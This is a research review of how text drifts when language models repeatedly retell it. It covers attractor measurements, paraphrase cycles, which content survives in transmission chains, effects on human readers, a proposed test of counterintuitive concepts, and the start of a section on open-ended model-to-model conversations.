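A slight preference can build up when each output becomes the next input, as with the invented mystical texts. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that repeated generation gradually fits content to models' preferences instead of people's. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that when models repeatedly revised their own work, they overestimated how much it had improved, and that their bias toward it grew over ten rounds.

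In a conversation, unlike a transmission chain, an unusual opening can still influence replies many turns later. Two conversations between the same models may therefore take longer to become alike than two chains would, if they ever do. This is an inference from how conversations work, and it suggests that varied openings are especially important in experiments on what models drift toward when left to talk.

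Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction when they gave models open-ended tasks than when they asked for close rephrasing. Bayesian iterated learning suggests this is because a request to rephrase makes the source text strong evidence about what to write, whereas a request to continue a story leaves more to the model's existing preferences. Ren and colleagues' finding about weak evidence fits this explanation, although they studied a logic puzzle rather than storytelling.

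### Selection from outside

Filtering what is passed on at each step can stop a preference from taking over. Ren and colleagues asked models to invent acronyms and passed each batch on as examples for the next. Models tended to produce acronyms that were also common words. When four of the first 20 examples were common words, the share later rose to 94%. When they passed on only examples that weren't common words, the share reached 25%.

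The filter's selection criterion matters more than how much it removes. The retraining experiments in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that did best on tests of comprehension and coherence sustained this structure, but keeping a random 70% didn't.

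Votes and feeds on a social network could also filter ideas. If the voters run on the same model as the writers, their votes will probably reinforce whatever the model already favours. Human readers may instead share the strangest posts, which would make those posts more visible to agents without changing how any agent retells them. Both effects are inferences, and neither experiment involved a real audience.

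### Human causes and their counterparts

The causes that drive transmission among people have only partial counterparts in models. The last column of the table is inference, not experimental evidence.

| Cause | In people | In language models | Should the human finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited recall | People forget most of a story, so memorable parts survive | The whole text is usually in the context window, but summaries and saved notes leave things out | Weakly in direct retelling, more strongly when an agent must choose what to save |
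| Evolved expectations | Early expectations about people, animals and objects make violations stand out | Models learn regularities from text, including fiction full of talking animals | Partly, but familiar violations may not stand out |
| Emotion | Threats and moral wrongs hold attention | Models learn patterns from emotional writing, and post-training changes their tone | Uncertain, and post-training could reverse it |
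| Costly commitment | Sacrifice is evidence that someone believes a claim | Most agents can describe a sacrifice more easily than make one | Probably not, unless other agents can check the cost |

If counterintuitive ideas spread among people mainly because they are easy to remember, their advantage should shrink when a model rephrases a text that is still fully in its context. The advantage might return if an agent can save only three sentences from a long discussion. If it remained even in close rephrasing, it would need another explanation, such as a preference the model learned from human stories.

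Whether language models are likely to favour ideas that violate expectations depends on why people remember such ideas. If people remember them because they are surprising, a talking fox should have little advantage in models, which have learned from many stories about talking foxes. If people remember them because they support further inferences, the fox could keep its advantage, since a model can easily continue a story about what a clever fox wants and whom it will deceive.

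The effect of emotion is harder to assess. A model could favour frightening stories by reproducing patterns in human writing, whether or not it feels anything. But companies train models to avoid harmful or abusive text, which could remove some of the threats and wrongdoing that people remember well.

Sacrifice as a sign of commitment may be the weakest parallel with human culture. An agent that writes "I fasted for a week" has given up nothing, and other agents may receive only the sentence. Editing its own persona file comes closer to a commitment, but the agent's owner can reverse the edit, and other agents may be unable to see it. Experimenters could test whether real sacrifice matters to agents by comparing how they respond to a sacrifice they can verify and to one they only read about.

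### Rival predictions

These causes lead to three predictions about which ideas models will favour. All three are inferences, although the first two build on the research above.

If models inherit human tastes, their retellings should keep or add counterintuitive, negative and social content, such as ghosts, threats and gossip. Base models should show this tendency at least as strongly as post-trained ones. If models kept such content no better than ordinary details in texts of the same length and style, that would count against the prediction.

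If post-training matters more, content should become calmer and more agreeable with each step, even when the first text is angry or frightening. The change should be weaker in base models and vary between companies that train their models differently. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would test this better than comparing two unrelated models.

Models might also favour ideas about their own condition, such as memory, identity and what happens when a conversation ends. This prediction is the most speculative, and the prompt alone could easily produce this pattern. A persona file that describes an agent's memory gives it an obvious topic, and human writing contains many stories about machines that wonder who they are. A fair test would be to give some agents a role unrelated to AI, such as running a bakery, and see whether their conversations still turned to memory and identity.

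More than one prediction could be right, because a retelling can keep an idea while changing its tone. A model might keep a ghost that walks through walls but have it forgive the person who wronged it. An experiment that measures only how positive the text is, or only counts supernatural beings, would detect just one of these effects.

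## How is the pull of an attractor measured in language models?

To choose between these predictions, researchers have to measure where retellings are heading and how strongly they move there. Perez and colleagues estimate both by comparing the first text in each chain with the last. This makes it easy to compare models and tasks, but noise can produce a similar result without any attraction. Their scores also describe a text's tone and style rather than its ideas.

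### The telephone game in detail

Perez and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They started from ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. They ran each model five times on every text for each of three tasks, which produced 1,800 chains of 50 retellings. Programs scored every text on four properties.

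| Property | What the score means |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | The probability, from 0 to 1, that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, according to a classifier |
| Positivity | A rating from −1 to 1, based mainly on a list of positive and negative words |
| Difficulty | The approximate years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words |
| Length | The number of characters |

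One starting text was an angry comment in which a Vietnam veteran ended a friendship and called the other person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the veteran still ended the friendship, but politely. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended with an essay on empathy and authentic relationships, and when the task was to continue it, with a loving farewell to a friend who had died.

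### Position and strength

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues plotted the final score of each of the 100 chains against its starting score and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × starting score

The intercept *I* is the final score the line predicts for a text that starts at zero. The slope *s* shows how much of the difference between two texts' starting scores remains at the end. A slope of 1 means all of it remains, and a slope of 0 means the starting score has no effect on the predicted final score.

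A line with intercept *I* and slope *s* relates a text's score at the start of a chain to its score at the end. The attractor's position is the score that the line leaves unchanged. Setting *x* = *I* + *sx* gives *x* = *I*/(1 − *s*). The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, the share of the distance to the attractor that a text covers over one whole chain.

Suppose *I* is 30 and *s* is 0.4. The attractor is then at 30/(1 − 0.4) = 50, and its strength is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A text that starts at 100 reaches 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 by the end of the chain. If the resulting text starts a second chain, that chain ends at 58, and a third ends at 53.2.

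| Retellings | Text that starts at 100 | Text that starts at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 38 |
| 100 | 58 | 45.2 |
| 150 | 53.2 | 48.1 |

Only the first row is for chains of the length that Perez and colleagues ran. The other rows hold only if the same line would apply again.

If each retelling covered only about 1.8% of the remaining distance, the strength would be 0.6.

As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten retellings and compared these estimates with the texts after 50 retellings. The scores had shifted in the predicted directions, although the researchers judged the match by eye.

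### Which attractors are strongest?

The slope was below 1 for every combination of model, task and property, so each had an attractor by this measure. Attractor strength probably differed by 0.22 to 0.42 between continuing a text, the most open-ended task, and rephrasing it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, 0.13 to 0.36 stronger than those for positivity, and toxicity scores quickly clustered near zero.

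Continuing a text and rephrasing it differ in more than how much freedom they give the model, so Perez and colleagues kept the task the same and asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction grew with the size of the requested change for every property except length, which can stay the same even when the meaning changes radically. Making the model's choice of words more random also strengthened attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued one.

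GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. For one starting text, Mistral 7B's first retelling was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine retellings Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who compared only the first retellings would have chosen the model that was more toxic by the end of the chain.

To study post-training, Perez and colleagues compared the base versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B with the versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training moved the attractors toward shorter and more difficult texts. It strengthened attraction for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty, but hardly changed the levels at which toxicity and positivity settled. These results only partly support the prediction that post-training makes retellings calmer. Instruction training seems to have made toxicity fall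 faster, but the base models' retellings were already moving toward about the same level.

### When noise looks like attraction

Errors in the scores can produce a slope below 1. Suppose retelling never changes how positive a text really is, but the program sometimes scores irony incorrectly or gives too much weight to one word. A rephrased text uses different words, so it gets a different error. If such errors account for 20% of the variance in the starting scores, the expected slope is 0.8. The method would then give an attractor with a strength of 0.2 at the average starting score, even though no text's tone had changed.

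Comparing chains of different lengths would help separate the two causes. Errors of this kind lower the slope only once, so it would be about 0.8 after both ten and 50 retellings. Attraction lowers it further with each retelling, so in the example with a slope of 0.4 after 50 retellings, the slope after ten would be about 0.83.

The slope of final scores against starting scores also falls if texts drift until the two are unrelated. The slope would then be zero and the strength of attraction 1, even if the final scores were scattered across the whole scale. Evidence of attraction should therefore include final scores that are closer together than the starting ones. Toxicity clearly meets this standard, but positivity does not when models rephrase texts, because its final scores are about as spread out as the starting ones.

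Random differences between runs can be large. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini respond to a growing transcript of its own output for 30 steps, then grouped similar endings. Without any interference, two runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time. So if a researcher inserts a new idea and half of the runs end in a different group, the idea may have caused only a small part of the change.

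Another safeguard is to compare a model's changes with random ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make chains of 300 successive changes to short computer programs. They accepted every valid result, so selection played no part. In 87% of chains across their experiments, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional algorithm that replaced random parts of the programs with random code showed no comparable convergence, so randomness alone doesn't explain why the models kept returning to the same structures.

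### Two attractors and one line

When the Llama 3 models retold texts, the positivity scores gathered around two values, which a single straight line can't represent. As an extreme example, if half of all chains ended at 10 and half at 90, wherever they started, the fitted line would be flat. The method would then give an attractor at 50 with the maximum strength of 1, although no text ended near 50.

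Two peaks can arise in two ways. Texts may keep crossing between the groups, as the invented plain and mystical texts do, and the proportions then eventually stop depending on the starting texts. Or each group may have its own basin, a set of starting texts that lead to it and never to the other group, so the starting text matters however long the chain runs.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) describe the condition that separates these cases in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They treat repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, where the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. The starting point is sure to stop mattering only if all routes eventually lead into the same set of states, and nothing guarantees this for language models. Researchers could look for separate basins by tracking whether individual texts ever cross from one peak to the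 other. The same question arises when two models converse.

Chains can also change suddenly. In one Mistral 7B chain, a text about making Chinese chess more accessible went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step, and later versions were almost entirely hashtags. Perez and colleagues removed such hashtags before their main analysis and reported the behaviour separately. A line through the first and last scores would not show whether or when a jump like this happened.

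### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Some chains end up alternating between two versions of a text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds, and had four of them do the same in Chinese. Each new version closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. For example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the US Senate's filibuster a "safeguard" that stops a majority "dominating the minority" and a "protection" that stops it "overpowering the minority".

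One score measures how closely a text repeats itself every two rounds, and equals 1 when every version is identical to the one two rounds before. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen 2.5 7B 0.86. A text that hardly changed would also score highly. Better evidence of a two-round cycle is that the odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones, while neighbouring versions differed more.

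Wang and colleagues argue that the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true, so a model that has to change its latest version can easily return to the one before. Their other experiments fit this explanation. When they also showed the model the previous version and required a paraphrase that differed from both, it settled into a three-step cycle. Two-step cycles also appeared in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text into another language and back.

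The cycles continued when Wang and colleagues chose randomly among four prompts or alternated between four models, which suggests that different models tend towards similar wordings. But when Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B, the attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models, so we can't calculate a mixed group's attractor simply by averaging those of its members.

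How a model chooses its words affects whether it repeats itself exactly. Geng and colleagues found that models which always chose the most probable next word soon began repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With the usual random sampling of words, chains in which GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rephrased a text kept producing new sentences for much longer. Between 66% and 76% of chains, depending on the source of the text, produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 of 500 steps. Still, much of each chain consisted of a small set of recurring sentences.

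Wang and colleagues had the models generate ten paraphrases in each round and kept the most probable, which may have made their cycles more regular. They also measured similarity, whereas Geng and colleagues counted only exact repeats. The results are therefore compatible, because a chain can keep returning to similar wordings without stopping at one text.

The method of Perez and colleagues can also miss a cycle. A chain that alternates between a short and a long version will have the same version after 50, 100 and 150 retellings, because these are all even numbers. Comparing only those points would make the cycle look like a single stable length.

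These experiments extend the evidence for convergence to some newer models. Gurkan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Geng and colleagues found that some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o-mini alternated with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both studies measured repetition, so they don't show whether the attractor positions and strengths measured in 2023 and 2024 models also hold for newer ones.

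### How the prompt changes the path

An instruction can prevent a chain from settling. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave a small DeepSeek model the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations". One prompt told the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its exact meaning, and another told it to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Each chain ran for 50 steps, and a separate program scored how similar the sentences were in meaning.

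With the first prompt, similarity between neighbouring sentences stayed high, between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means the same. With the second, it mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and the sentences never settled around one meaning. The experiment shows that the prompt can determine whether a chain settles. Because it used only one model and one starting sentence, it doesn't show whether chains from many starting points would settle in the same place.

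This result is compatible with the finding that attraction grew when Llama 3 8B had to make radical changes, because the two experiments measured different things. A chain could change its subject at every step while remaining polite throughout, so it could have a strong attractor for its level of toxicity and none for its topic.

Prompts can also hide a model's own tendencies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may make them preserve more of it than they otherwise would. It proposes comparing that instruction with a neutral request to relay the message and with a request to be inaccurate. The same concern applies to the rephrasing task of Perez and colleagues, who told models not to change the meaning.

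### From scores to ideas

A score for tone can miss a complete change of subject. The essay on empathy and the farewell to a dead friend both replaced an insult with warm language, so they could get similar scores for toxicity and positivity even though they share almost no ideas. Meaning can also change when a model is told to preserve it. Tacheny's sentence about music didn't mention emotion at the start, but by the end it described a "profound, shared emotional experience".

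*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) objects that most experiments with chains of models rely on translations or social content instead of facts that a program can check. Checkable facts would show exactly what a chain had lost or altered, but not whether a story still had the same point. *Lost Before Translation* adds human readers at the end of each chain to find out how the changes affect their understanding, trust and judgement.

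Gurkan and colleagues compared the programs once in full and once with details such as directions and actions blanked out. Most of the variation was in the details, while the underlying structures kept recurring. A similar test for stories could ignore names and adjectives and record who does what to whom. A ghost that punishes a thief would then count as the same idea in a cheerful retelling and a frightening one, but as a different idea if the ghost forgave the thief.

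## Which content survives when language models retell it?

To learn which ideas last, researchers mark the separate facts, events and claims in a text and check which ones remain after each retelling. An early version of ChatGPT kept threats, gossip and bad news better than other content, much as people do. In longer chains, a newer model removed expressions of doubt and competing points of view, and turned disgust into hope. Researchers still have no good evidence on whether models favour minimally counterintuitive ideas.

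### Five human experiments repeated with ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT texts from five experiments with people. In four of the experiments, they asked it to shorten the text, leaving out information if necessary, and then repeated the request on each new summary, for three steps in total. They ran each chain five times and compared how much of each kind of content ChatGPT kept, averaged over the steps.

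| Text | Content ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Difference in share kept (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple prepare for a dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 5.8 |
| A young woman takes a long flight | Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 |
| A student's life in Colorado | Social information | Information about one person alone or about the weather | 32.1 |
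| Reports on three products | Warnings of physical harm | Other statements | 52.3 |
| Two creation myths | Negative, social and biologically counterintuitive content | Other kinds of content | 7.6 |

All five differences were statistically significant and matched the direction of the human results. But the largest, from the product experiment, is hard to interpret because ChatGPT chose statements from a list instead of summarising a story. For example, it read a report on running shoes and picked the seven of eight statements that a friend thinking of buying them most needed to know, then six of those seven, and so on until three remained.

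Two of the eight statements were warnings, for example that the shoes could cause sprained ankles. Other negative statements, such as that the fabric may smell, had only a seven-point advantage over neutral ones. A chain kept five of the eight statements on average over its five rounds. If the 52-point figure is the gap between warnings and neutral statements, then ChatGPT kept both warnings in practically every round. However, this may be due more to the question than to a general tendency to keep threats, since any sensible adviser would mention sprained ankles before the range of colours.

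The text about the student, Nancy, had four parts of equal weight: hot weather and forest fires, a search for a swimming pool, a missed lecture, and an affair with a married professor that left Nancy pregnant. In the original experiment, people retold the parts in separate chains and kept the affair no better than the search for the pool. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined the parts into one text with the affair at the end, and most of the advantage of social information then came from the affair. They suggest that ChatGPT may favour emotional material. Joining the parts could also explain the result, because a summary of Nancy's life can omit the forest fires more easily than her pregnancy.

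The story about the flight contained eight negative events, eight positive ones and eight ambiguous ones. The 11.7-point difference means that ChatGPT kept about one more negative event than positive events at each step. The ambiguous events show that ChatGPT changed content as well as dropping it. In one, a young man takes an old woman's bag and could be either helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details negatively, as people had. This consistent direction suggests attraction, whereas the other results in the table mainly concern selection by omission.

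ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first summary. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with 116 short stories and no instruction to summarise. By contrast, 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new. One story described a lonely man who bored his neighbours with politics while his wife was away. By the second human retelling, he was arguing about politics with his wife. All three of ChatGPT's versions began with an older man who was often alone. A three-step chain can therefore show what ChatGPT leaves out, but little about where longer retelling would lead.

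Repeating a chain five times shows how much ChatGPT's output varies, but not whether the result would hold for another story. Four of the experiments used only one or two texts each, so their results could depend on details of the plot or the order of events.

### The creation myths

The fifth experiment, which used two myths, comes closest to testing religious ideas. In one, a couple flee to an empty world and leave their child in a hammock hung from the sky. Hairs from the father's chin become spiders, and a spider becomes a snake after the child pulls off its legs. In the other, a boy builds an island with the help of ants and birds. People who retold these myths had favoured negative content, social content and violations of biological expectations, such as hairs becoming spiders. Acerbi and Stubbersfield therefore combined these three kinds of content and compared them with all the other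 content the coders had classified.

The combined advantage of 7.6 points doesn't show that counterintuitive details survive better. If the three kinds of content had equal weight, negative and social content could each have an advantage of 11.4 points and counterintuitive content none, and the combined figure would still be 7.6. The supplement plots the kinds of content separately but gives no statistical test of biological violations on their own.

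The comparison group also included mental and physical violations. Talking animals, the most common counterintuitive characters in the folktale survey, would presumably count as mental violations, so the experiment may have placed them in the comparison group and the spiders in the favoured group. Some statements counted in both groups. For example, the elders' disapproval of the couple's marriage was both gossip, which was in the favoured group, and moral content, which was in the comparison group.

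The experiment can't test Boyer's prediction about the number of violations either, because the coders classified individual statements and did not count how many expectations each character or object broke.

### What remains after 100 steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara followed texts much further. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. Every step had the same instruction, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". At the end of each chain, they asked the model to share the result with a human reader.

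One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 facts in it. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name, Riverside, survived in every chain, while quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within three steps. But Riverside was the only place name and appeared in the first sentence, so its survival may have more to do with its role in the story than with a general tendency to keep place names.

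A second experiment gives stronger evidence of an attractor. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners and weight, in language that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts' certainty scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale and converged near 4.4 after 100 steps. The gap between the average scores of the five most cautious texts and the five most assertive ones shrank from 3.06 to 0.25, about 8% of its original size. That corresponds to an attractor strength of about 0.92 on Perez and colleagues' measure.

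However, all ten texts were about sweeteners, so 4.4 may reflect what the model had learned about the evidence on that topic. Repeating the experiment with a well-established claim, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, would show whether the model moves every topic toward the same moderate certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrasing made medical texts steadily more certain. The two findings are compatible if most medical texts start out less certain than the level models move them toward.

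Disagreement survived less well than facts. A balanced text about data privacy began with three perspectives, but an average of only 0.91 remained after 100 steps. All the texts acknowledged trade-offs at the start, but only 59% did at the end. The later texts tended to present "pillars" or "principles" for understanding the issue instead of describing what different people thought. The text became only slightly more partisan, as its advocacy score rose from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale. The count of perspectives may overstate the loss, because it relied on keywords associated with each perspective, which a paraphrase could omit.

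An argument's survival also depended on which other arguments accompanied it. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses, and four about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Two in each set were "strong", meaning that they raised concerns people find especially relevant and persuasive. When models retold all four arguments in a set together, the strong ones kept 25% of their main points and the weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

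Strong arguments had little or no advantage when each argument was retold alone. The environmental argument for apartments, for example, kept 34% of its points when retold alone but only 14% when retold with other arguments. On average, competition reduced retention by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and three for strong ones, although with only eight arguments this difference wasn't statistically significant. Competition for space could also explain why Nancy's affair survived so well once it shared a text with the weather and the missed lecture.

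### Errors that return in cautious language

Each of these chains began with one text and received no further information, whereas on the web new claims keep arriving from many sources. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated small communities in which models wrote articles from conflicting accounts, then read some of their own articles before writing more. The experiment used 12 facts, each with a false version. For example, a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars took place in Washington, DC, but the false accounts placed it in Houston.

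For every fact, each of four models ran a separate community of two writers, who produced articles over five rounds. In every round, outside accounts supplied the false version three times as often as the correct one. From the third round, writers in one branch also received the two articles from the previous round. Writers in a comparison branch received more outside accounts instead, so both groups had the same amount to read.

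In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when writers reread earlier articles and in 85 of 96 when they didn't, an increase of 7.29 percentage points (95% interval 2.08 to 13.54). One model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles. Writers explicitly endorsed the false claims in 14 articles when they reread earlier ones and in 22 when they didn't. This change of −8.33 points may be due to chance (interval −22.92 to 6.25).

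An article can preserve an error without endorsing it. For example, several writers reported that community posts placed the NASA briefing in Houston, which gave the next writer the complete false claim to repeat. Quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly from the library article, but that task was different. Gemini had to compress a single consistent article to about 50 words. Liu's writers had to produce 180–230 words from contradictory accounts, and saying who believes what is an easy way to reconcile them.

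Liu then tested whether the details in the returned articles caused the errors to persist by making those details vaguer. In one article, the edit replaced the words placing the event in Houston with "one location". Across the 12 facts, such edits made almost no difference. In one run, 36 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it, whether or not the old articles were edited. The outside accounts still mentioned Houston, so writers didn't need the old articles to reproduce the mistake. The experiment shows how errors persist when outside sources keep repeating them, but it can't show whether they would persist through recirculation alone.

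### Negative events and calmer language

Model-written text tends to sound more positive than human writing, according to research cited in *CLEAR* (2025). That appears to conflict with ChatGPT's tendency to keep bad news. The emotional posts in *Lost Before Translation* help explain the difference. All five versions described someone who had left a job after five years, accepted another and was moving to Seattle, but each had a different dominant emotion (anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope). A model then judged which of these emotions best described each retelling.

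| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 steps | Still dominant after rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety usually remained dominant through 100 steps, which fits ChatGPT's tendency to keep threats and bad news. But the posts became less negative, and because the judge had to choose one of the five emotions, it could still label a post as angry when only a little anger remained.

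Disgust disappeared much faster, and 61% of the disgusted posts became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the chains remove moral judgement. But the angry post also described a betrayal and a wish for retribution, and its anger survived. Perhaps the facts of the story matter more, because a new job in a new city sounds hopeful without the expressions of revulsion.

The findings seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted events, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the kind and strength of emotion. A retelling can keep the detail that a passenger had a nasty cold but describe it calmly. In a separate experiment with posts of varying intensity, the intensity of an excited post fell from 5.05 to 1.50 on a seven-point scale. The original writer was both thrilled and terrified, but the post ended up sounding slightly negative,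 so the retellings may have muted the excitement more than the fear.

Chain length explains less. After ten steps, disgust was still the main emotion in only 16% of the posts that started with it, so most of that change happened early. Anger and anxiety hardly declined between the tenth and hundredth steps.

Who the text was for seems to matter more. A single request to share the posts with a human reader cut anxiety from 96% to 27%, although 100 steps addressed to other agents had barely affected it. But writing for people doesn't always make a text more cheerful. ChatGPT was presumably writing for people when it kept more negative events than positive ones. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), models' summaries of news interviews shifted from neutral to negative in 7.3% to 8.6% of cases, and from negative to neutral in at least 8.9%. Breithaupt and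 colleagues found that the emotion in ChatGPT's retellings stayed very stable over three steps.

Differences in the material probably contribute as well. A summary of a difficult journey has to include some of the difficulties, but a model can easily end a post about a new job on a hopeful note.

The effect of the model itself is unknown. The two systems were developed roughly three years apart, and changes in post-training may have made newer models less likely to keep negative content. To test this, researchers would need to give the same texts and prompts to several generations of models. Scoring events and tone separately would show whether a newer model omits the passenger's cold or just describes it more gently.

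### Effects on human readers

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of five studies. Participants read either an original text or a version that had passed through 100 steps and the final rewriting. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, while readers of the transmitted version answered 42% correctly. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the renovation. The loss of facts had no significant effect on participants' support for the project.

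People rated the retold texts about sweeteners as more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive. For the cautious text, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share it rose from 3.19 to 4.20. Readers of the retold text about the campus speaker noticed that something was missing, and their agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46.

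Emotional writing lost much of its appeal when language models retold it. Readers found an intense personal post less genuine after retelling, and their rating of whether it would "stick with" them fell from 3.98 to 2.74. They were no more willing to share the retold version than the original.

These ratings suggest that human readers could favour different content than the models do. If people choose which model-written texts to pass on, they might spread polished factual claims and ignore emotional stories that models have toned down. However, the participants only reported what they would do and didn't share any texts.

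### A direct test of counterintuitive ideas

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models pass on minimally counterintuitive concepts better than ordinary or highly counterintuitive ones. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that Boyer's theory of such concepts might explain why belief systems about AI spread so easily, but the memory experiments it cites tested people.

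The closest evidence is *John and the hammer broke the vase* (Biró, 2025), a conference abstract about image generators. The title makes sense only in a cartoon-like world where a hammer can act on its own. When asked to draw such sentences, the generators treated the hammer as an ordinary tool unless Biró used more complex prompts. They had evidently learned some of the expectations that counterintuitive concepts violate. Biró didn't test retelling, but if language models apply similar expectations when they retell stories, living hammers might gradually become ordinary ones, much as the ghosts disappeared from Bartlett's chains.

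A direct test could begin with perhaps 50 ordinary things and give each of them zero to four violations. A tree might have these versions:

| Violations | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | It grows beside a well |
| 1 | It also listens to conversations |
| 2 | It listens and can never die |
| 3 | It listens, can never die and lets people walk through its trunk |
| 4 | It does all this and stands in two villages at once |

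Adding ordinary details to the shorter descriptions would make all five the same length. Each story would include things with different numbers of violations, and these numbers would be swapped between versions, so that the tree would be ordinary in one version and highly counterintuitive in another while playing the same part in the plot. Independent coders would need to check the scores, because readers might treat the last tree as a spirit, and its description would then contain fewer violations.

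The test would also need things that are strange without being counterintuitive, such as a tree hung with hundreds of shoes. *Counterintuitive Concepts Across Domains* describes an experiment on human memory that included bizarre concepts and controlled for inferential potential, a concept's usefulness for explanation and storytelling. The test would need a similar control for moral content, which improved recall in Beebe and Duffy's experiments. If a story has a tree that overhears a murder plot, for example, models might keep the tree in their retellings because of the murder.

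Each model should get separate prompts to rephrase each story closely, shorten it by half, retell it freely, and save only three sentences for later use. Comparing the results would show whether any advantage for counterintuitive ideas depends on the model having to leave something out.

The models should come from several companies and include both base and post-trained versions. Base models continue a text more reliably than they follow instructions, so both versions should get the same examples of retelling first. Otherwise, a difference between their retellings might only reflect how well each version follows instructions.

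The possible results would have different meanings:

| Tendency in the models | Which concepts would survive best | How surviving concepts would change |
|---|---|---|
| They favour minimally counterintuitive ideas | Those with one or two violations | Ordinary things gain a violation, and very strange ones lose some |
| They favour surprise | Those with the most violations, and bizarre ones | Ordinary things become stranger |
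| They favour ordinary expectations | Those with no violations | Violations disappear or turn into metaphors |

Coders would have to count each surviving concept's violations at every step to detect attraction as well as selection. Minimally counterintuitive concepts would be attractors if ordinary trees and trees with four violations both tended to end up with one or two, just as cautious and assertive texts about sweeteners both became moderately certain.

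Asking models which ideas they expect to spread would not replace running the chains. *Bias Cascade* (Yao, 2026) reports 30 simulated experiments, based on classic human studies, in which models could correctly judge the direction of an effect but still fail to reproduce it when they played the participants. Similarly, a model trained on Boyer's work could probably explain why a tree that listens is memorable, but still leave it out when retelling a story.

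## What do two models left to talk to each other drift toward?

Two models in an open-ended conversation have no source text to shorten or rephrase, so what they write depends mostly on their own tendencies, which differ from model to model. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, usually went from questions about consciousness to effusive thanks, then to mystical poetry, strings of emoji or silence. Later Claude models stopped doing this, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tends to design systems instead. When different models talk to each other, they often pick up some of each other's habits, though not equally.

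### From consciousness to silence

The name "spiritual bliss" comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the company's tests of both models. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them only a brief, open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". It then counted the words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

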